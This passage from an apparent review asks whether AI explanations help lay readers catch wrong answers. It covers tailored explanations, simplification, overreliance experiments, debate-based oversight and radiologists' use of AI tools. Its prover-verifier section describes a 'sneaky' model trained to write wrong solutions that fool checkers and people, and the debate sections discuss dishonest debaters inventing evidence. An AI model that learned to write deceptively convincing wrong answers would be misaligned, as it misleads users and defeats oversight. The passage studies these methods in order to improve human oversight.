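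If a new model raises the share of right answers from 70% to 90%, a reader who cannot check them will be misled less often, but she will be no better at telling which answers are wrong. A developer who tracks only accuracy would not see this. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out that there has been no standard measure of whether a model's justifications help users tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They propose that developers treat this "error verifiability" as a separate quality of the model.

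## Experiments that adapt explanations to the reader

In most of those experiments, everyone in a group got the same kind of explanation, whatever they already knew. Language models make it easy to write a different explanation for each reader. There is good evidence that adapting explanations this way can help people understand difficult material, but very little that it helps them notice wrong outputs.

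### How a system adapts an explanation

A system that adapts an explanation's content, wording or format to the reader needs information about that reader, which it can get from a stated role, a measurement or a conversation.

Adapting an explanation to the reader's role takes the least effort, because the designer only has to add a line to the prompt, such as a request for an explanation suited to a patient. But the prompt would be the same for a retired nurse as for a patient who has never heard of cholesterol.

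*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) tested a tutoring program on students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. The program showed these students explanations along with its hints and prompted them to spend longer on the explanations if they left too quickly. They used the explanations more, learned more and felt they understood the hints better. They also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, but this difference was not statistically significant.

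In a conversation, readers adapt the explanation themselves by asking questions. This works only for questions they think of, and the tenant would not have thought to ask about changes in writing.

AI experts interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) expected language models to make personalisation much easier. One also pointed out that the AI "doesn't really know what my knowledge level is". A chatbot could ask users how much they know, but people overestimate their understanding even of everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets.

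In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations seemed to convince people without AI experience the most, whether the AI was right or wrong. This makes plain text risky for people without a technical background, even though it seems the obvious choice for them. A designer who picks the format novices respond to best may be picking the most persuasive one.

### One prediction, three narratives

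*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to clinicians, patients and data scientists. It starts from SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model gives the average person a 50% risk and a particular patient 70%. SHAP might attribute +15 points to her blood sugar, +10 to her weight and −5 to her age, which add up to the 20-point difference.

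XstrAI turns these numbers into a narrative in five steps:

1. A program fills in a card with the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP contributions and the kinds of claim that the narrative must avoid, such as claims about causes or treatment. All three versions use the same card.
2. A language model called the Framer plans the narrative for one type of reader. It chooses the order of the features, the tone and the cautions.
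3. Another language model, the Narrator, writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A third, the Reviewer, checks that the text adds nothing to the card, keeps the direction and relative size of each contribution, describes the model's behaviour and not a diagnosis, gives no medical advice and suits the reader.
5. If the text fails, the Reviewer sends it back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, at most twice.

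In one stroke case, the Narrator listed all the main features as reasons for the positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had counted against it. The Reviewer flagged the error for correction.

The shared card is a sensible way to keep the claim and the uncertainty the same in every version, but any mistake on it can reach every reader. About 5% of the people in the stroke dataset had had a stroke. Musicco and colleagues discarded most of the others so that the model trained on equal numbers of people with and without strokes. A 70% risk from such a model would correspond to about 11% at the dataset's real stroke rate, for the same reason that the mole's 83% became one in six in family practice. If the card lists the risk as 70%, all three narratives could repeat that figure, even if each is well adapted to its reader.

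The patient's version also departs from the card more than the other two do. It leaves out her measured values, and it reorders the features, moving those she could change, such as her body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places and those such as age down by 0.31. Musicco and colleagues intended both changes, but they say little about another result. A language model read the narratives and inferred which way each feature had pushed the prediction. Its answers agreed with the card almost perfectly for the clinician and data scientist narratives, but only about 70% of the time for the patient narratives. Agreement was about 99% for narratives from a model simply told to write for a patient. XstrAI's patient narratives may have been vague about direction rather than wrong, but a patient who cannot tell whether her weight raised or lowered the estimate is missing important information.

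### Who evaluated the narratives

Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, did most of the evaluation. They correctly matched XstrAI's three narratives to the intended readers in all 208 cases. When they ranked its narratives against those of simpler systems, its narratives for clinicians and patients came first. Its narratives for data scientists came third, behind two versions of a single prompt that just named the reader. The models agreed closely about the patient narratives but much less about the clinician ones.

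Only 15 people took part: five medical specialists, five data scientists and five lay people acting as patients. Each rated six XstrAI narratives, and none saw any from another system. The only evidence that readers prefer XstrAI to the alternatives therefore comes from language models.

The lay people agreed that they understood what had influenced the prediction (4.2 out of 5) but were neutral on whether the explanation had increased their trust (3.0). Musicco and colleagues see room to improve the trust score. However, a neutral score seems reasonable, because the underlying model was right only 68% of the time on diabetes and 77% on stroke, and so probably got nearly 60 of the 208 cases wrong. The researchers did not ask participants to tell the right predictions from the wrong ones.

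Researchers could run such a test with existing material. They could give one group of lay people the patient version, another the clinician version, and a third only the prediction, then compare how many right and wrong predictions each group accepted.

### Rationales written to a reading level

An earlier experiment varied only the wording. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) asked four language models to classify texts and explain each answer in three sentences to a sixth-grade, middle-school, high-school or college student. They scored the explanations with standard readability formulas, which use measures such as sentence length and syllable count. The scores moved in the right direction but by less than requested, and tended towards a medium level.

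Five people then read 200 rationales about whether tweets were hateful and guessed the intended reading level of each. They were right 23.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing among four levels. All five had degrees and a background in computational linguistics or machine learning, so their guesses do not show whether a sixth-grader would have found the simplest versions easier.

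Readers did somewhat better in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), which adapted explanations of task plans for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts. In a construction example, they identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time, against 33% for guessing. In a farming example, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. They still tended to understand more with the adapted versions, so an explanation can help readers even if they don't notice whom it is for.

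Hsu and colleagues also asked their five readers whether they agreed with the model's label after reading its rationale. The readers agreed with 78.3% of the labels. On the full dataset, only about 51% of the labels from the two models that wrote these rationales were correct. If the 200 examples were typical, the readers accepted at least about 56% of the wrong labels.

This bound is rough because whether a tweet is hateful is partly a matter of opinion, and the "right" label was the one most of the original annotators chose. Also, nobody judged the labels without seeing rationales, so the experiment cannot show that the rationales caused the agreement.

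### What easier texts do to readers

The best evidence that simplification helps understanding comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues gave 4,563 people difficult passages from fields such as medicine, law and finance, either in the original or simplified by a Gemini model. The researchers excluded anyone who had studied the subject. Participants then answered five-option multiple-choice questions.

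People answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones. The gain was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points. It was similar when people could not look back at the text, so the simplified texts did more than help them find answers faster.

Confidence rose too, by 0.24 on a five-point scale, and it rose significantly in more subjects than accuracy did. This does not prove overconfidence, because the scale used phrases like "somewhat confident", which can't be compared directly with the share of right answers. But people with simplified texts still got more than half of the questions wrong. The questions tested only whether people understood a passage, not whether they could tell if it was true.

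Guidroz and colleagues note that over half of US adults read below a sixth-grade level. By one standard formula, XstrAI's patient narratives are at about a twelfth-grade level, so many patients might struggle even with the version meant for them. (The formula is crude, and short sentences can still be hard to follow.)

Psychologists had already found that easy texts can make readers too sure of themselves. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) had lay people read science articles written either for the public or for experts. People who read the popular articles trusted their own judgement more and were less inclined to consult someone more knowledgeable, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The Psychologist reports that they also agreed more with the articles' claims. The researchers suggest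 that jargon reminds readers how complex a subject is, while an easy article leaves them feeling they have more or less the whole picture.

If this also happens with AI explanations, a wrong answer could do more harm in plain words than in legal terms, because the tenant might have gone to an advice centre if the answer had been in legal terms.

It is unclear how general this effect is. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* suggests that readers would probably be less confident about tectonic uplift than about coffee and strokes. In a later preregistered experiment with 1,467 lay readers, easier wording did not make research summaries seem more trustworthy, although trusting a text is different from trusting one's own judgement of it. Popular articles also tend to sound more certain than scientific ones, so some of readers' confidence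 may come from missing caveats rather than simple words. If so, a designer could keep the simple words and restore the caveats.

### What language models leave out of summaries

Language models often drop caveats when they summarize research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that extended a finding from the people studied to people in general, changed it from past to present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.

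One original text concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A parent who read only the summary would not know that the finding covered only 26 weeks.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' would have.

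Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made their summaries more likely to contain broad claims, nearly doubling the odds across the models given that instruction. DeepSeek's summaries of medical abstracts made broad claims more often than the originals did, by 26 percentage points with the simple prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 11 points to 4, and the Claude models overall did not differ significantly from the originals. All these models date from March 2025 or earlier.

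The measure counts some harmless changes as overgeneralising. For example, it counted a summary that said coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the original said it "did not", which would mislead few readers. The experts were also writing for other experts, so the comparison does not show that journalists would do better. Most importantly for adaptation, Peters and Chin-Yee never asked a model to write for lay people. A model that has to be both brief and simple may cut more qualifications, but the study did not test this.

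Developers can work to reduce the errors that simplification introduces. Guidroz and colleagues had one Gemini model score how readable each simplified text was and another subtract points for lost details, distortions and invented facts. They revised the simplifier's instructions over 824 rounds before choosing a version. When a patient asks a chatbot to rewrite an answer, the new version has usually not gone through similar testing.

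### Comparisons of adapted and uniform explanations

An experiment must randomly assign people to adapted or uniform explanations, and include some wrong outputs, to show that adaptation reduces overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason ran one of the few such experiments (*Adjust for Trust*, 2025), but they adapted explanations to people's trust in the AI rather than their knowledge.

Lay people answered science questions with two possible answers, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses for short cases. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's advice and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their first answer differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust adopted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its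 right diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried giving reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. Other groups always saw the explanations or never did. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. The table compares the adaptive groups with those that never saw explanations, across three combinations of task and AI.

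| | Reasons for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons against it, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Overreliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Both added together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final answers | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

Always showing people explanations helped less and sometimes did harm. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw reasons in favour of the AI's output. Lay people who always saw reasons against it did worse when their trust was high and the AI was overconfident.

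These results are promising, but they do not firmly establish that adaptive explanations work better than uniform ones. The significance tests compared adaptive explanations with no explanations, not with explanations shown every time. Explanations also affect trust, so low-trust moments in one group may involve different people and questions from those in another.

A change in the acceptance threshold could also explain part of the gain. Overreliance and underreliance add up to 1 − (*H* − *F*), so a lower total means a larger gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. That gap can grow without any improvement in discrimination. With a *d′* of 1, a very strict reader (*c* = 1) accepts 31% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones, a gap of 24 points. At a neutral threshold (*c* = 0), she accepts 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. Encouraging sceptics and cautioning enthusiasts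 would move both groups towards a neutral threshold. This would benefit them, but it wouldn't show that they had become better at recognising errors.

Doing the same for the tenant would also be hard. The participants found out after every question whether the AI had been right, which gave them good reasons to revise their trust. They also reported that trust each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

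Adapting explanations through conversation did worse. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with an AI's advice. Some explored explanations on a dashboard, while others asked a chatbot questions, such as what was the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Chatbot users understood the AI somewhat better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. This overreliance was even greater when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that exploring the explanations made people think they understood the AI better than they did, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth.

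Other comparisons measured speed or preference:

- In a learning task in *Let people fail!* (2024), people with adaptive explanations acted faster during training, but the researchers found no difference in what they did in the assessment afterwards.
- People in *Less or More* (2025) preferred explanations that were always visible to adaptive ones that appeared at the wrong moments.

Most of this research therefore does not show whether patients catch more wrong predictions with an explanation designed for patients than with one designed for doctors, or with none.

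### Understanding an explanation and checking it

Readers can hardly check an explanation they don't understand. The argument for adapting explanations is that clearer wording could help readers understand them well enough to check them.

However, understanding the words of an explanation is not enough to judge it. In the science experiment described earlier, from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could not solve a problem had enough background to follow one-sided rationales, but they did only about as well as random guessing when given them.

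Three invented versions of the advice about the dog show what clearer wording can and cannot do:

- "Oral consent may operate as a waiver, absent a no-oral-modification clause."
- "Your landlord said yes, so he may not be able to change his mind now."
- "Your landlord said yes, so he may not be able to change his mind now. This may not apply if your contract says that changes must be in writing. Look for a heading such as 'Variation'."

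The legal version contains the crucial exception, but the tenant would probably not recognise it. She would understand every word of the two-clause version but have nothing to check. The longest version is just as easy to read and directs her to the right page of her contract. Readability scores and satisfaction ratings might be the same for the two plain versions, or might even be higher for the shorter one.

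A system can write the longest version only if it already has the exception. Rewriting ChatGPT's original answer for a tenant, a lawyer or a sixth-grader would have produced three clear texts that all left the exception out. Lay readers also cannot make some checks, such as judging the border of a mole, however the explanation is worded.

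## Experiments that make errors easier to notice

If an explanation gives readers no way to check an answer, rewording it cannot add one. Researchers have therefore tried giving people something else to check, making them think before they accept an answer, presenting opposing arguments, and training models to write text that is easier to verify. Many of these methods reduce overreliance, but some do so only because people accept fewer answers overall, including correct ones.

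### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight obscure questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A simulated chatbot got four of the eight right. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

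| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the *d′* values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more believable than the right ones.

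Explanations mainly lowered the acceptance threshold. Sources barely changed it but raised *d′* by 0.49, about three times the standard error of that difference, which is good evidence that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People with sources still got only 53% of the questions right.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. Participants accepted wrong answers 63% of the time when they opened a source and 76% of the time when they didn't. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. The sources were also better than a chatbot's often are, because all were real and relevant and most were accurate. Some participants said that seeing links at all made an answer more credible, so a fake source could do harm even if nobody opens it.

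People can also become more confident in an AI's answer after researching it themselves, even when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found this in the second of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, where participants researched GPT-4's answers online. For example, a tenant who searches for "landlord verbal consent waiver" will find plenty of pages about waiver that seem to confirm what ChatGPT told her.

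In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge factual claims. People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate as people who read passages from a search system, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but people did no better than with the passages. Adding explanations to the passages did not help either. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

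A reader can sometimes find a contradiction without any outside source. One wrong explanation used by Kim and colleagues included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

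Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may be partly due to those three questions. All three were among the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and none were among the 12 for right ones. In this small collection, a reader who spotted a contradiction could safely reject the answer, yet most people accepted it. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which seems sensible.

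The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence. Of the 21 consistent explanations, 12 supported right answers, so consistency should raise a reader's confidence in an answer only from 50% to 57%. Highlighting would not have helped the tenant with the dog, because ChatGPT's advice was consistent but left out the requirement that changes be in writing.

### Making people think first

Other remedies, which researchers call cognitive forcing, leave the explanation as it is and try to stop people from accepting the answer too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked.

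People overrelied on AI less with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. This makes it hard to persuade people to use these designs. The benefit was larger on average for people with a high need for cognition, so cognitive forcing could widen the gap between people who like to examine an argument and people who don't.

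It is hard to predict who will benefit from which design. *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit All* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some people saw which details of the application drove the AI's prediction, and others saw a more general account, such as a rule the AI followed. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the specific details seemed to make people with a low need for cognition (a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) less likely to copy its error, but made people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it.

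This reversal is based on only 133 decisions (p = 0.041), and the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to the text, people copied the AI in 11% to 28% of cases, but the regression implies rates between about 60% and 80% for the job applications. Giving different explanations to people with different personalities because of this result would be premature.

Cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance simply by making people stricter about all advice, including correct advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) looked at both how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. They gave 400 people LSAT logic questions and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers changed the advice in one of three ways: they added a warning that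 it might be wrong, highlighted its uncertain parts, or left out the explicit answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

The changes reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and generally did not improve appropriate reliance. They raised the threshold for accepting advice without clearly improving people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People also sometimes became more confident after wrongly following or ignoring the advice, which would make the mistake harder to correct.

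That is roughly what we would expect if people, like the tenant, lack knowledge and not just effort. Answering first made no significant difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiment either. Cognitive forcing is more promising for a family doctor who could catch an error but is in a hurry.

### Why debate could help someone who cannot check an argument

A reader who can't find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it if somebody pointed it out. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, with a person as the judge. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

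Suppose one model argues that the tenant can keep her dog and another tries to win by showing that she can't. The second model has a strong incentive to tell her that her contract may require changes in writing, and which heading to look under. She could not have raised this point herself, but now she can read one page of her contract instead of having to judge a question about the law of waiver.

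She can also learn from what the opponent doesn't dispute. If a well-informed opponent who wants to win never disputes that the landlord's promise counts as evidence, that part is probably sound. She can't infer this from a lack of objections in a one-sided rationale, because nobody was looking for mistakes. In the model with *a* and *b*, a good opponent lowers *b*, the chance that a wrong answer convinces her, without lowering *a* as much.

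*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

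*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with language models as debaters. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

| Experiment | Who argued | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |

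Judges without any help were right 60% of the time in the later experiment. Since an AI argues for each answer in a debate, judges can't raise their accuracy just by trusting AI more. The gains in the first and third rows therefore come from judges getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Human debaters quoted slightly less text per round than single advisers did, and the debates were shorter, so seeing more of the story doesn't explain the judges' higher accuracy in debates either. When judges went wrong with a single adviser, it was most often because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest one. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

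GPT-4 was too weak a debater to show the same benefit. It often repeated quotations and barely responded to the other side. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges rejected them 87% of the time, compared with 60% when dishonest human advisers defended them. The benefit of debate may therefore grow as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found signs of this when they used language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

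### When debate fails

In these experiments, the single adviser was much less trustworthy than a normal chatbot, which chooses its own answer and is usually right. People might do better by just believing such a chatbot than by judging a debate.

Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case in their first study. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and participants knew that it was usually right. Everyone could talk to the model before giving a final answer, but half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

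People who had read both arguments ended up 73% accurate and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone was 75% accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped people when the model was wrong. But they also made people move less towards the model's answer in general, and didn't detectably improve how well people distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (p = 0.48). People seem to have become more reluctant to accept the model's answers in general, rather than better at telling which were wrong.

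Reading two arguments once is a weak form of debate because neither side responds to the other. It is closer to reading the two-sided explanations that seemed to help people judge answers to science problems.

Judges also need evidence they can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. A short debate may not be enough even when there is a text to argue about. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) concluded that debate could make readers less accurate, particularly if they had little incentive to abstain when unsure.

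In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on many tasks, using weaker language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend an assigned answer. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters selecting the right passages rather than from judges weighing arguments.

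The tenant's problem is a mix of both kinds. A debater could quote her contract, which she can check, or cite a court ruling that she doesn't know how to interpret.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments that few lay people know about. The debates had no hidden text or verified quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

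This is encouraging, but the low starting point makes the gain look better than it is. The debate group's percentages are based on 92 people. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, as its standard error is about 5 points. It is 9 points higher than the single-adviser group's final accuracy, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points. The experiment shows that debate can make people doubt wrong beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that debate leads them to right ones.

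How much debate helps also depends on what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate but fell by 1.3% with a single adviser. The largest gain, 15.2%, was among people who already held mainstream beliefs. Debate may do less for people who start with mistaken views, although they have more to correct.

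A debate can also fail because the critic isn't good enough or the judge doesn't examine what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied both problems on coding and logic tasks. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The study tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

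In three pairings, debate made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In these pairings, the critic was also better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge usually worked through the problem itself before deciding.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. One judge checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to tell which problem mattered more. A lay reader could easily make the same mistake as these judges and weigh an objection as another opinion instead of checking it.

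Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds made no measurable difference. If this holds for people, a chatbot could answer, ask an independent model for the most serious objection, and show the reader both, without staging a long debate. The objection would have to be specific enough to check. Telling the tenant to look for a heading such as "Variation" in her contract would help her, but telling her that "the law here is complicated" would only make her more hesitant.

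### Training a model to write checkable solutions

The remedies so far work with explanations that models already write. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, as described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. The stronger model, called the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges them:

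1. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it tries to solve the problem, and in the sneaky role it tries to write a wrong solution that looks right.
2. The researchers use the known answers to train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
3. They then reward the helpful prover for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
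4. They repeat the process, training the verifier on the new solutions as well as the old ones, so that it learns to resist tricks that worked before.

The sneaky role is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. Without it, the helpful prover might learn to satisfy a careless verifier with superficial features such as a confident tone. Because the correct answers are known, the helpful prover gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing, whereas a model trained only on human approval could be rewarded for one.

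The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So text that a small model can check easily can also be easier for people to check, even though the training did not use people's judgements. But the same process taught a model to mislead people, so the benefit depends on developers releasing the helpful version.

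When the researchers trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less heavily optimised ones. But according to OpenAI, training for checkability improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

Readers who can follow the steps of a clearer solution may catch enough of the remaining errors to make up for the model's lower accuracy. Other readers would be better off with the model that is right more often, because they can't use the added clarity.

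School mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because every step is on the page, most adults can follow it, and the researchers have an answer key. Legal advice often has no agreed answer to train on, and its most serious error may be an omission. A small verifier could learn to detect when tenancy advice never mentions changes in writing, but only if its training included examples of that omission. Its skills might also differ from a lay reader's. Advice could be easy for the verifier to check because its standard terms appeared thousands of times in the training data, even if the tenant has never seen them.

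### Giving no explanation

If an explanation makes people more willing to accept answers but no better at judging them, a designer could leave it out. The system could show a calibrated confidence score, refer the reader to someone who can judge the answer, or do both.

Leaving out the explanation is not enough to make people notice most errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants accepted 78% of the wrong answers that came with no explanation or sources. But 65% of people who saw such an answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of people who saw a wrong answer with an explanation. People seem less satisfied with a bare answer, which is useful if the system then tells them whom to ask.

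A confidence score can help a reader separate right answers from wrong ones when she can't do so herself. Suppose a legal chatbot is right 70% of the time and gives 100 answers. It marks 60 of them as 90% likely to be right and the other 40 as 40% likely, and both figures are accurate. As in the earlier example, acting on a wrong answer harms a tenant four times as much as acting on a right one helps her.

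| What tenants do | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on | Net result, in units of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all 100 answers | 70 | 30 | −50 |
| Act only on the 60 marked 90% | 54 | 6 | +30 |

The tenants who get the other 40 answers can take their questions to an advice centre. None of them has to understand waiver to follow a rule for when to act and when to ask, and the chatbot could apply that rule for them.

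The calculation depends entirely on the confidence scores being accurate. In the earlier experiments, the scores tracked accuracy on the puzzles but not on the law school questions. People do follow confidence scores. Cau and Spano found that when the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision. But that analysis left out the wrong predictions, where high confidence could be just as persuasive. The scores also have to be accurate for the reader's own kind of question, and the clinics' 83% was not accurate for the family doctor's patient.

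A system could also use the reader's confidence to decide which cases to refer. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, they were right on about 77% of the rest, so the system could refer those cases. Carro and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they combined several groups who had read debates. Accuracy was 61% overall and 75% when readers' confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but readers were that confident in only 28% of their judgements. The method could fail with one-sided rationales, which can raise a reader's confidence without making her more accurate.

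Referral takes up doctors' and lawyers' time, and it does not help readers who have nobody to go to. The EU rules on automated decisions also prevent some organisations from withholding reasons.

Even without a rationale, the patient with the mole would still need the warning about recent scratches and a date for seeing a specialist.

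## Interviews, field studies and surveys

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which outputs were right and could compare people who saw different versions. Researchers who study people at work usually have neither advantage. If a radiologist ignores an AI's mark on a scan, it may take years to find out whether she was right, and nobody can see what she would have done with a different tool. But her patient is real, more scans are waiting, and she may have used the same tool for years, and these conditions are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

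### Radiologists in three departments

For ten months starting in January 2019, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched 40 radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside (*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, 2022). Three departments each used an AI tool that had done well in published tests, and none of the tools explained its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the AI's, which differed from theirs in most cases.

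| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Circles around possible nodules (small growths) | Shapes around areas it classed as malignant | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| What radiologists could check it against | A CT scan in thin slices, and earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images and health records | One X-ray and a textbook |
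| What they found hardest without the AI | Finding every nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality was malignant | Little, as they saw it as a simple comparison |
| What they did when the AI disagreed | Investigated, and often changed their minds | Glanced at the area and usually dismissed the result | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed their minds |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each circle, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. In one case, the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined all three, accepted two and rejected the other. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists were checking the tool's output against their own evidence, with no explanation to help them.

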